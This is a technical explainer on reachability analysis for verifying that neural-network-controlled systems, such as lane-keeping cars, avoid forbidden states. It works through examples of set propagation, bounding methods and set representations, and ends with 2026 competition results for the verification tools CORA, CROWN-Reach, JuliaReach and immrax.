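# Reachability analysis: checking whether a learning system can enter forbidden states in ordinary operation

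## What reachability analysis computes

Reachability analysis is a family of mathematical methods for finding every state a system can reach, given where it may start and what may happen to it along the way. It is mainly used to check safety. Engineers define the states the system must never enter, such as a car being outside its lane or two aircraft being closer together than the rules allow. They then compute the states the system can reach and check whether the two sets overlap. If they don't, the system is safe, provided the engineers' model of it is right. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, list other uses, including fault detection and predicting where surrounding traffic could be.

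Much recent work concerns systems in which a neural network chooses the actions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data or by trial and error. In general, nobody can work out from the weights what rules the network follows. A network that has steered a vehicle well through thousands of simulated journeys may still steer it badly from a state that never came up in those simulations.

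Reachability analysis is older than neural controllers. In 1978 Gregor von Bochmann used it on communication protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages between programs. The analyst lists every combination of the programs' states and the messages in transit, and looks for faults such as a deadlock, where each program waits for a message that no one will send. Model checking, which began in the early 1980s, applies this kind of exhaustive search to discrete systems in general, and the hardware industry now relies on it. In the 1990s researchers extended the idea to continuous systems and to hybrid ones, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. In a heated room, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the heater is either on or off. The usual model of such a system is the hybrid automaton, a finite-state machine with differential equations attached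 to its states. Control theorists came to the subject independently. *On the distributed backward reachability problem for large scale systems* (2021) notes that they have long studied backward reachability as controllability.

The computation changed when reachability analysis moved from protocols to cars. A computer can in principle visit the states of a finite protocol one by one, but a car's sideways position can take infinitely many values, so a program has to compute how whole sets of states change over time.

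### The model and the sets that go into it

The state of a system is the list of variables that, together with whatever inputs come later, determines what the system does next. For a car keeping its lane it might consist of the offset from the lane centre, the heading and the speed. Write x(k) for the state at time step k. The dynamics are then a rule for getting from one step to the next:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

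The control input u(k) is the controller's output, such as a steering angle. The disturbance w(k) is everything else that affects the next state, including wind, sensor noise, other drivers, and the error in f itself. The function f describes the plant, the physical or software process that the controller acts on. A controller is a rule π that sets the input based on the state, u(k) = π(x(k)). In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, this rule is called a policy. The controller and plant form a closed loop when they run together, each affecting the other. Once the controller is fixed, the system's path depends only on its starting state and the disturbances.

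The engineer must declare four things before any computation. The initial set X0 contains all states in which operation may begin. The disturbance set W contains all values that w may take. The forbidden set F, also called the avoid set, the unsafe set or the bad states, contains the states the system must never enter. The horizon N is the number of steps the analysis covers. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, add an operating domain, the region where they expect the system to stay and over which they define the controller.

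Reachability analysis computes the forward reachable set one step at a time, starting from R(0) = X0. Each R(k+1) is the set of all states f(x, π(x), w) with x in R(k) and w in W. The union of R(0) through R(N) contains every state the system can reach within the horizon, and the system is safe over that horizon exactly when none of these states is in F.

A discrete-time model does not describe what happens between two steps. A fast vehicle could pass through a thin obstacle between steps without the model showing a collision. Tools for physical systems therefore often describe the plant by a differential equation and compute a set containing every state it can reach during each whole interval, while the controller updates its input only at fixed times. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach.

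### A lane-keeping car, by hand

Let x be a car's offset from the lane centre in metres. At each step the controller steers back a tenth of the offset, so that u = -0.1 x, and gusts and bumps push the car sideways by at most 0.1 m. With a plant that simply adds these up, x + u + w, the closed loop is

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| at most 0.1.

The car starts anywhere in [-1, 1], and the forbidden set is |x| above 1.2.

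Multiplying [-1, 1] by 0.9 gives [-0.9, 0.9], and adding any w between -0.1 and 0.1 widens that to [-1, 1]. So R(1) is the same interval as R(0), and so is every later reachable set. The car can never be more than a metre from the centre, so it always stays at least 20 cm from the forbidden set.

The interval [-1, 1] is an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves once inside it. The best possible result is an invariant set that contains the initial set and misses the forbidden set, because it shows that the system avoids the forbidden set at every future step, not just up to a fixed horizon. Any interval [-r, r] with r at least 1 is invariant here, since 0.9r + 0.1 is then no larger than r. Smaller intervals of this form are not invariant, because a car that starts in the centre and meets the full push to the right at every step moves to 0.1 m, then 0.19 m, then 0.271 m, and gets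 arbitrarily close to 1 m without reaching it.

Few real systems are this easy to analyze. Wang and colleagues note that invariants are still hard to compute for systems with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics, which is why most tools for neural controllers analyze only a bounded time horizon.

### Ordinary operation, testing and adversarial robustness

The claim about the car covers every start in the initial set and every sequence of disturbances from the disturbance set. Ordinary operation means anything within these declared sets, with nobody trying to make the system fail. The vocabulary can wrongly suggest an attacker. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, describe control and disturbance as the two players of a game, and other authors call the disturbance adversarial. The opponent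 is a proof device, since a guarantee holds for every disturbance w exactly when it holds for the worst w. That worst w may be just a crosswind that blows steadily from one side.

Testing differs from reachability analysis because it samples runs. If the forbidden set began at 0.9 m and the car started in the centre, a constant push of 0.1 m would carry it past 0.9 m at the 22nd step, so the system would be unsafe. But if a simulation drew each w independently and uniformly between -0.1 and 0.1, the offsets would have a standard deviation of about 13 cm. That puts 0.9 m almost seven standard deviations out, so millions of simulated steps would very probably never show the failure. The simulation would be misleading because it treats the wind at each step as independent of the wind at earlier steps.

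Falsification actively searches for a run that breaks the specification instead of waiting for one to turn up. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from verification. If the search finds such a run, engineers have a concrete failure to repair, which is very useful in practice, but if it doesn't, they have learned only that this search found nothing. Industry still uses sampling widely because, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, it scales to systems far beyond what proofs can handle.

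Reachability analysis is also easily confused with the study of adversarial robustness. The standard robustness question is whether a small change to a picture, typically one that an attacker has computed, can alter the label a network gives it. This is open-loop analysis, because it concerns a single pass through the network. Many tools for it exist, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) says they provide statements about a network's possible outputs for a given set of inputs.

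In a closed loop, each output helps to determine the next input, so small errors can add up. Suppose a neural network replaces the lane-keeping rule, and an open-loop proof shows that its steering correction is within 3 cm of the intended -0.1 x in every state. An error of 3 cm has the same effect as 3 cm of extra disturbance. If the network errs outwards each time, the greatest possible offset grows from 1 m to 1.03 m, then 1.057 m, and passes 1.2 m at step 11, so the car can enter the forbidden set even though every output is within tolerance. Conversely, a network can be sensitive at some inputs without making the car unsafe, if the loop keeps the resulting errors from building up.

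### Two backward questions

Backward analysis starts from the forbidden set and finds the states from which the system can reach it. The same name is used for two different sets, whose definitions differ in the order of a few quantifiers.

First suppose the controller π is fixed. Let B(0) = F, and let B(j+1) consist of F together with every state x such that, for some w in W, the next state f(x, π(x), w) lies in B(j). Then B(N) contains every state from which some sequence of values of w in W would make the system enter the forbidden set F within N steps under this controller.

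Now suppose the controller can choose any input in U, the set its actuators allow. Let C(0) = F, and let C(j+1) consist of F together with every state x such that, for every u in U, some w in W puts f(x, u, w) in C(j). Then C(j) is the set of states from which no choice of control guarantees staying out of F for the next j steps. If π uses only inputs in U, C(N) is contained in B(N), because the unrestricted controller can always choose the same inputs as π.

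The difference matters in practice. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. Its controller brakes at 5 m/s², the brakes are capable of 9 m/s², and a wet road may reduce either figure by up to 1 m/s². With the road at its wettest, the stopping distance v²/2a is 400/8 = 50 m under the controller and 400/16 = 25 m under the hardest braking. At that speed, any car closer than 50 m is in B, and any car closer than 25 m is also in C. Between 25 and 50 m, the controller may brake too gently to avoid a crash, but a component that overrode it in time could still prevent one. Below 25 m, no amount of braking can prevent a crash if the road is at its wettest.

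Wetzlinger and Althoff draw the same distinction for whole input histories rather than single steps. A state belongs to their unavoidable set if, for every input history, some disturbance history leads to the target. They show that this set is the intersection of the sets obtained by fixing each input history in turn. They also warn that many similar definitions share the name "backward reachable set" but differ in whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires first comparing the quantifiers in their definitions.

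The test changes when the target is a goal that the system ought to reach. A state is unsafe if even one of its possible successors lies in the forbidden set, but it counts as reaching a goal only if every possible successor lies in the goal set. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish the states that *may* reach a set from the states that *must*, and a tool that confused the two would give invalid guarantees.

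With a fixed controller and exact sets, we can work either forwards or backwards, because R(0) to R(N) miss the forbidden set exactly when B(N) misses the initial set. We can check this with the car in its lane. A state can enter the forbidden set in one step only if 0.9|x| + 0.1 exceeds 1.2, which requires |x| to exceed 1.22. Any such state is already forbidden, so B never grows beyond F and stays clear of [-1, 1].

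Forward and backward reachability can give different answers when a controller is free to choose the input. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, examined eight forward and backward constructions. Any of them works for a safety analysis when the input takes its worst value, but when it takes its best value, only the backward reach tube (the backward set over the whole time interval) always gives the right answer. For example, a car heading for a wide wall may be certain to crash, hitting the left part if it steers left and the right part if it steers right. No single point of the wall is hit under every input, so a forward computation of the states reached under every input includes none of the wall. Methods that compute the unavoidable set generally use a value function, which assigns to each state the best outcome that control can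 still secure from it.

### What no algorithm can do

So far the sets have been exact, which is easy for an interval on a line. In general, computing them exactly is impossible because reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of the problem correctly in finite time. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) states this result for hybrid systems in general. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) reports that it holds with only three variables, even if a point moves at a constant velocity within each region of space and changes velocity only at the borders. The same paper cites timed automata, whose continuous variables are all clocks, as a class for which reachability is decidable, though deciding it still takes a lot of computation in the worst case.

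*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) cites a proof of the result that covers hybrid systems which, if they accept one run, must also accept every run close enough to it. The result therefore can't be dismissed as a trick that relies on infinitely precise numbers, which no physical system could use.

Reachability is undecidable for systems with neural-network controllers, even when the plant only copies the control input into the next state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this by building a network that simulates a two-counter machine. The network uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A two-counter machine is a simple computer with two whole-number counters and a program that can add one to a counter,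 subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Three numbers fully describe the machine's state: the current line and the values of the two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the forbidden set is the line that reads STOP. An algorithm that always decided reachability would therefore decide whether any such program halts, which Marvin Minsky proved impossible in the 1960s. The construction needs only a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

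The undecidability proof relies on unlimited time and counters that can grow without bound, and a lane-keeping car has neither. Some of these problems become decidable over a bounded horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that reachability is semi-decidable for plants that a certain kind of automaton can describe, including piecewise linear models that can express adaptive cruise control. A program can check one step, then two, and so on, and it will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable. If none is reachable, it may run forever. Undecidability rules out a procedure that always finds either a proof of safety or a failure, but a particular system can still be proved safe, as the lane example can in one line.

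Analyzing a single pass through a network is easier, but still hard. The problem is to decide whether, given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network, some allowed input produces an output that meets the constraints. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed the same result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, but their proof had gaps. For example, it relied on guessing an input and checking it, without showing that a suitable input of manageable length exists.

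The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either on or off. If the on/off pattern is fixed for the whole network, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can solve the problem in reasonable time. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Even with one hidden layer and one output, the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. For a small region of inputs, however, many units often stay on or stay off throughout, so a tool needs to consider both cases only for the others. A closed loop makes the problem harder because the network runs once per step, so over a horizon of 50 steps the same 300 units appear 50 times.

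### Over-approximation, and what a failed proof means

Tools therefore approximate the reachable set in a way that errs in only one direction. An over-approximation is a computed set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the larger set does not overlap the forbidden set, neither does the true one, and the model is safe. A method that guarantees an over-approximation is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe. This guarantee covers only the model, so the real system may still be unsafe in a gust stronger than the disturbance set allows.

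Computing intervals that are too wide can cause false alarms. Suppose the lane-keeping car follows its exact rule again, but the program adds 3 cm to either side of each interval at every step. The intervals grow just as they did for the inaccurate network and overlap the forbidden set at step 11, even though the car never leaves [-1, 1]. An engineer could not tell from the overlap alone which system fails and which is safe forever. If the program adds only 1 cm per step, the intervals never grow beyond 1.1 m and the proof succeeds.

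Proving danger requires different evidence, either a concrete run from the initial set into the forbidden set or an overlap between the forbidden set and an under-approximation, which is a computed set that lies wholly inside the true reachable set. If a tool can prove neither safety nor danger, the result is inconclusive. The tool can then try again with shorter time steps, or split the initial set into pieces and analyze each separately. Both refinements take more computing time, but Althoff and colleagues note that with enough of both, the error can in principle be made as small as desired.

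Forward analysis sometimes fails to certify a safe system because of the shape it uses to enclose the reachable states. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), a neural network steers a vehicle past an obstacle, to one side from some starting points and to the other side from the rest. Every trajectory is safe, but the forward tools in the paper's comparison cannot certify the vehicle because they enclose all its possible positions in one convex shape, which has no dents or gaps. A convex shape that contains both streams of trajectories must also contain the space between them, where the obstacle stands. The backward analysis works back from the obstacle, finds that the vehicle starts outside the set of states that could lead to a collision, and certifies it.

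## How a set of states is carried forward through a neural controller

A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals, perhaps ten times a second, and holds its output constant until the next reading. The time between readings is the control period. During a period that starts at time t, the plant follows its differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) with the input u fixed at π(x(t)), the network's output for the state at the start of the period.

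Forward tools follow the same schedule, but with a set of states in place of a single state. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, describe the loop, and most tools for neural controllers run some version of it:

1. Start with a set X that contains every state possible at the sampling time. In the first period this is the initial set.
2. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in X.
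3. Let the input take any constant value in U, and enclose the plant's motion over the period. The tool usually cuts the period into shorter intervals and computes one enclosure, called a flowpipe, for each.
4. Compare each flowpipe with the forbidden set. If they overlap, the proof fails.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new X, and go back to step 2.

The loop is sound by induction. If X contains every possible state at one sampling time, then U contains every input the network can produce, the flowpipes contain every path the plant can take, and the new X contains every possible state at the next sampling time. This holds however oversized the sets are, but any excess carries over into the next period and can make the result useless within a few periods.

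### Why the sets grow too large

A car's offset x from the lane centre is between -1 and 1 m. The controller sets a sideways speed of u = -0.5x metres per second and holds it for one second, so the offset becomes x' = x + u = 0.5x. The true range of x' is therefore [-0.5, 0.5].

Suppose a program first works out the range of u, which is also [-0.5, 0.5], and then adds it to the range of x, giving [-1.5, 1.5]. To reach 1.5 m, the car would have to start a metre to the right of the centre and then steer further right, which this controller never does. The program's interval is too wide because it doesn't account for the dependency of u on x. After ten periods the interval extends about 58 m on either side of the centre, while the real car is within a millimetre of it.

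Combining two good tools can cause this error. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes early methods that computed the controller's output range with one tool and passed it to another that analyzed the plant. Each tool's own bounds could be tight, but the combined sets were loose after a few control periods.

The other main source of growth is wrapping, which comes from forcing a set into a shape that doesn't fit it. Suppose the plant turns the state by 45 degrees about the origin in each period, and the program stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. After one turn, the smallest such box around a square of side 1 has side √2. The program then turns that larger box and encloses it in another. After eight turns the real square is back where it started, but the program's box has side (√2)^8 = 16.

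### Ways to store a set

Much of the difference between tools comes from how they store sets. The simplest way is to store an interval for each variable, which together form a box. A box needs only two numbers per variable and takes very little computation. But it is exact only when every variable can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so it cannot represent the fact that u depends on x, or that a square has rotated.

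A zonotope is a set of the form

c + β1 g1 + β2 g2 + ... + βq gq, with every β between -1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and the vectors g are the generators. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators give a polygon with more sides. The shape is always convex and symmetric about its centre. To apply a linear map, a program multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. The result is exact, so a rotating square keeps its size. Zonotopes can also preserve dependencies between variables. If the program writes x = β and u = -0.5β with the same β, it computes x + u = 0.5β and recovers the true range.

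The drawback of a zonotope is that its list of generators grows, because adding two independent zonotopes joins their lists and every nonlinear neuron adds a generator for its error. Tools therefore replace many generators with fewer from time to time, which enlarges the set a little. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, measured the resulting loss in networks with 200 neurons per layer, where each layer added about 200 generators. Cutting the list to 128 reduced the share of the input plane they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points.

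A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors. The set of points (α, α²) with α between -1 and 1 is a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent because it is not convex. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are again polynomial zonotopes, so if one step of the plant is a polynomial, the program can compute its effect exactly. But the number of terms grows with each multiplication, so the program eventually has to simplify them. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), is an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope, whatever its degree, equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so tools have to replace the sigmoid with a polynomial and add a bound on the error.

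A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a stated region. In reachability analysis, x is usually the initial state, and the polynomial may also depend on time. Evaluating the model at a particular initial state gives a box that contains the state the system reaches from there. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation, as opposed to one that encloses only the range of reachable states. They don't count polynomial zonotopes as functional, because the zonotopes' factors need not be the initial-state variables. Shared factors still record how the current state variables depend on each other.

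Taylor models are exact for polynomials up to the chosen degree, and everything else goes into the remainder. They can take a lot of computation, because a polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has up to 1,820 terms, and a system with 12 state variables needs one such polynomial for each variable.

### Passing straight lines through the layers

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function to each sum. The weighted sums are easy to handle because they are linear, so the difficulty comes from the activation functions.

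Consider a ReLU whose input z lies in [-1, 2]. Its graph is flat at zero until z = 0 and then rises to 2. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph is (2/3)(z + 1), and the graph never goes above it. Nor does the graph go below the line az, for any slope a between 0 and 1. So

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1) for every z in [-1, 2].

For any interval [l, h] with l negative and h positive, the upper line is h(z - l)/(h - l). If the interval doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is a straight line over it, so the bounds are exact.

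Any a in the permitted range gives a sound bound, but some values give tighter bounds than others. On [-1, 2], the region between the two lines has area 1.5 when a = 1 and area 3 when a = 0. On [-2, 1], the two areas are swapped. The bounding method CROWN picks slopes by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts them to tighten the final bound.

CROWN applies these lines layer by layer, starting from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. To get an upper bound, the program replaces every unit with a positive weight by its upper line and every unit with a negative weight by its lower line. This leaves a linear expression in the units of the layer before, so the program can repeat the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, it swaps the lines. To draw a unit's lines, the program needs the range of that unit's input, which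 it finds by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

Here is a small network that steers roughly like the rule u = -0.5x. It has two hidden units, with inputs

z1 = 1.5x + 0.5 and z2 = -1.5x + 0.5,

and its output is u = -0.25 ReLU(z1) + 0.25 ReLU(z2). When x is in [-1, 1], both z1 and z2 range over [-1, 2], so the lines above apply. With a = 1 they give

u ≤ -0.25 z1 + 0.25 · (2/3)(z2 + 1) = -0.625x + 0.125

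u ≥ -0.25 · (2/3)(z1 + 1) + 0.25 z2 = -0.625x - 0.125.

These bounds allow u to be anywhere in [-0.75, 0.75], whereas plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [-0.5, 0.5]. But the bounds also keep track of how u depends on x. Substituting them into the plant equation x' = x + u puts x' between 0.375x - 0.125 and 0.375x + 0.125, and hence in [-0.5, 0.5], which is its true range. Using the exact interval for u instead loses the dependence on x and gives the looser range [-1.5, 1.5]. So a tool that gives the tightest output range for a network is not necessarily the best one to use in a closed loop.

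*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) makes this substitution for plants with linear dynamics. For each face of the next set, the method determines whether a larger control input would move the state towards that face or away from it, and uses the upper or lower line accordingly. The result is a linear function of the current state, and a linear program finds its largest value over the current set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, extends the method to plants with polynomial terms and to controllers with limits on their output. It also presents a closed-form formula that gives the same bounds as the linear program about ten times faster.

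### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Two straight lines fit a curved function badly when the set of inputs is wide. ReachNN therefore replaces the whole network with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. It begins by putting a box around the current set of states and evaluating the network on a regular grid of points in the box. It then blends these values into a Bernstein polynomial. For a function g of one variable on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

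B(x) = Σ g(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 - x)^(d-k), summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The formula uses only the network's outputs, so ReachNN can handle ReLU, sigmoid and other activation functions, even mixed in one network.

A polynomial that closely matches the network at sample points could still be far off between them. Huang and colleagues bound the error everywhere by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the network and the polynomial both have such a limit, the gap between them can't grow by more than a known amount between neighbouring sample points. ReachNN measures the gap at the sample points, adds that amount, and uses the total as its error interval. The polynomial and its error interval have the form of a Taylor model, so the plant calculation can use them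 directly and largely preserve the link between u and x.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of 12 variables needs 4^12 network evaluations, nearly 17 million, in every control period. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions.

Their own tool, POLAR-Express, avoids the grid by working through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a Taylor model of the current state, written in terms of the initial state. At each layer it multiplies by the weights, then replaces each neuron's activation function with a polynomial in one variable plus an error interval, and combines this with the incoming model. The output is a Taylor model of the control input, still in terms of the initial state. For smooth activations, the tool tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial,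 combines each with the incoming model, and keeps the one that leaves the smaller error. The polynomial that fits the activation more closely doesn't always leave the smaller error after this step.

POLAR-Express has a special method for ReLU. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial never goes below it, and when the interval contains zero, the gap between the two is largest at z = 0. POLAR-Express lowers the polynomial by half this gap and uses plus or minus the same amount as the error interval. On [-1, 2], the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is the upper line (2/3)(z + 1). Its gap at zero is 2/3, so the error is ±0.33. Degree 2 reduces this to ±0.22, and degree 3 to ±0.15.

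Wrapping still affects Taylor models, because their remainders are intervals. Each layer multiplies the remainder by a matrix, which turns and stretches the box. Drawing a new box around the result at every layer would enlarge it, as in the 45-degree example. POLAR-Express therefore uses symbolic remainders. It keeps the original interval and the matrices that act on it, multiplies the matrices, and draws a box only at the end. In the rotating example, the eight turns multiply to the identity matrix, so this method would return the original square instead of one 16 times as wide.

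This takes more memory, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly. It also does not remove every error, because it applies only to the linear part of each activation polynomial, and POLAR-Express converts the remainder back to an ordinary interval after it passes through the network.

### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set helps because all these approximations are tighter on smaller sets. With the rule u = -0.5x, applying the crude interval calculation to [-1, 0] and [0, 1] separately reduces the range of x' from [-1.5, 1.5] to [-1, 1]. Ten equal pieces give [-0.6, 0.6]; the true range is [-0.5, 0.5]. In the two-unit network, cutting at x = -1/3 and x = 1/3 leaves three pieces in which each ReLU is either always on or always off, so the linear bounds become exact.

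Splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Ten pieces per variable means a million pieces for a system with six variables, and each needs its own run of the whole loop. Tools therefore try to cut only where it helps. A fast method can also make more cuts in the same time than a precise one. The linear bounds of Everett and colleagues are looser than those of an older method based on semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimization. But they are so quick to compute that, with splitting, the method reduced the excess size fivefold in 1/150 of the time.

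DeepNNC, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, relies only on splitting and does not carry a set through the network. It treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the initial state, computes that function at individual starting points by running the closed loop, and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound its values between those points. Suppose two starting points 0.1 apart lead to final values of 0.2 and 0.4, and the Lipschitz constant is 3. Then no starting point between them can lead to a value below (0.2 + 0.4)/2 - 3 · 0.1/2 = 0.15. The tool repeatedly splits the interval with the lowest bound until that bound is close enough to a value it has computed.

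This method doesn't accumulate errors from one period to the next, and it doesn't need access to the network's weights. But its bound can be wrong if the Lipschitz constant is too small, and the safe value given by a general formula grows exponentially with time. The search also nests one variable inside another, so each additional variable in the initial set multiplies the work.

### How CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach combine the parts

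*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that entered the 2026 round of an annual friendly competition for verification software. Each tool combines the parts above differently.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to pass sets through the network layer by layer, and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons. It combines this with its existing methods for linear and nonlinear plants. For most problems, CORA begins by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with sets, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and so doesn't by itself prove that the failure is real. If no run fails, CORA tries to prove that the system is safe.

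JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it has to convert between the two kinds of set in every control period. The user can set the degree of the Taylor polynomial separately for time and for the state variables to trade precision against computation. Wang and colleagues class both CORA and JuliaReach as tools that enclose ranges. They expect such tools to accumulate more error than functional methods when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large.

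CROWN-Reach extends CROWN's linear bounds to closed loops. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on the controller's output, then combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant, so the control input remains a function of the state. To tighten the result, it splits the set of states using branch and bound and analyzes the pieces in parallel. Graphics processors can speed up the network analysis, which lets it scale to very large networks, while the Taylor models run on ordinary processors. CROWN-Reach also searches for failures by sampling.

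The fourth entrant, immrax, offers two algorithms. One combines CROWN's bounds with interval analysis, and the other carries forward polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. Both build a larger system in which a single trajectory gives an over-approximation of the reachable set, so one simulation replaces a long series of set operations. But in immrax's analysis, the controller updates its output continuously instead of holding it for a control period, so its proofs apply to a slightly different closed loop from the one the other three tools analyze.

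### Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes

Most of these tools use Taylor polynomials at some step, and Xie and Alanwar argue that this is a poor choice when sets are wide. A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point, so it is very accurate near that point but can be inaccurate in the rest of a wide set.

For some functions, raising the degree of the Taylor polynomial can increase the error. The sigmoid is smooth for all real z, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers πi and -πi. Those points are at distance π from zero, so the Taylor series around zero converges only for z between -π and π. For a set that extends from -4 to 4, each extra term eventually adds to the error. Controllers that blend smoothly between two modes often use a sharper sigmoid, such as 1/(1 + e^(-z/τ)) with a small τ. Its series around zero converges only for z between -πτ and πτ,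 which is about ±0.79 when τ = 0.25. The range of convergence is narrowest when the set is centred on the switch between modes, where the controller's behaviour changes fastest.

Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which match the function at points spread over the whole interval and packed more closely near its ends. For functions like the sigmoid, the error then shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each extra degree, however wide the interval, though a wider interval needs a higher degree. Their figures for the greatest error on [-4, 4] show the difference:

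| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so the error of even a degree-4 Taylor approximation is large enough to make the enclosure nearly useless. Bernstein polynomials do converge, but slowly.

The new method changes only the polynomial that replaces each nonlinear function. It first bounds the function's argument by an interval, fits a Chebyshev polynomial over that interval, and computes a guaranteed error bound. It then evaluates the polynomial exactly on the polynomial zonotope and adds the error as an interval. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the Taylor version, so any difference between the two comes from the choice of polynomial.

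In closed loops the gain was much smaller than in the table. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version could certify initial sets about 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could in three families of test systems, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for a spring-mounted cart with a sigmoid or tanh controller (tanh is another S-shaped function). Earlier runs showed larger gains in some of the families, but the gains shrank once Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds.

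A small gain can still decide whether a proof succeeds. In two 100-step tests, the Taylor enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev version proved that the system stayed within its limits and reached its goal. Xie and Alanwar chose starting sets between the two methods' limits, so the tests show that such cases exist but not how common they are. On the published benchmarks they tried, with the original starting sets, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits. Chebyshev polynomials brought no benefit for ReLU networks and did somewhat worse on single ReLU layers. All these proofs apply to a discrete-time model of the plant, and covering the motion between steps would need a further enclosure.

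The main obstacle to larger gains was wrapping, the excess width that builds up because the method stores its accumulated errors after each step in a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the tests with a sigmoid switch, the true reachable sets never became wider than about 1 and eventually shrank to a point, but at high polynomial degrees both the Taylor and the Chebyshev enclosures grew uncontrollably once the stored box reached a width of about 1. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the repeated boxing, which no choice of polynomial can fix. They leave a method that carries the errors in a rotated frame to future work.

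## What the forward tools could verify in 2026

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, the developers of CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 shared benchmark problems, and Sasaki and colleagues published the results. Each team submitted its tool in a software container with scripts to run it, and every tool ran on the same hardware (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*). The running times still depend on more than the methods, because the tools use different programming languages and their developers chose settings separately for each benchmark.

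The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane benchmark has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6), excluding some aircraft-advisory networks whose nine outputs are used only to pick one piece of advice.

The table shows how long each tool took to prove the specification, or what happened instead. "Unsafe" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the team reported no result. The table leaves out several instances that the tools settled within eight seconds.

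| Benchmark | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 11 s | 7.1 s | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s | conflicting |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | inconclusive | 67 s | 825 s | – |
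| Airplane | 12 | 20 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | – |
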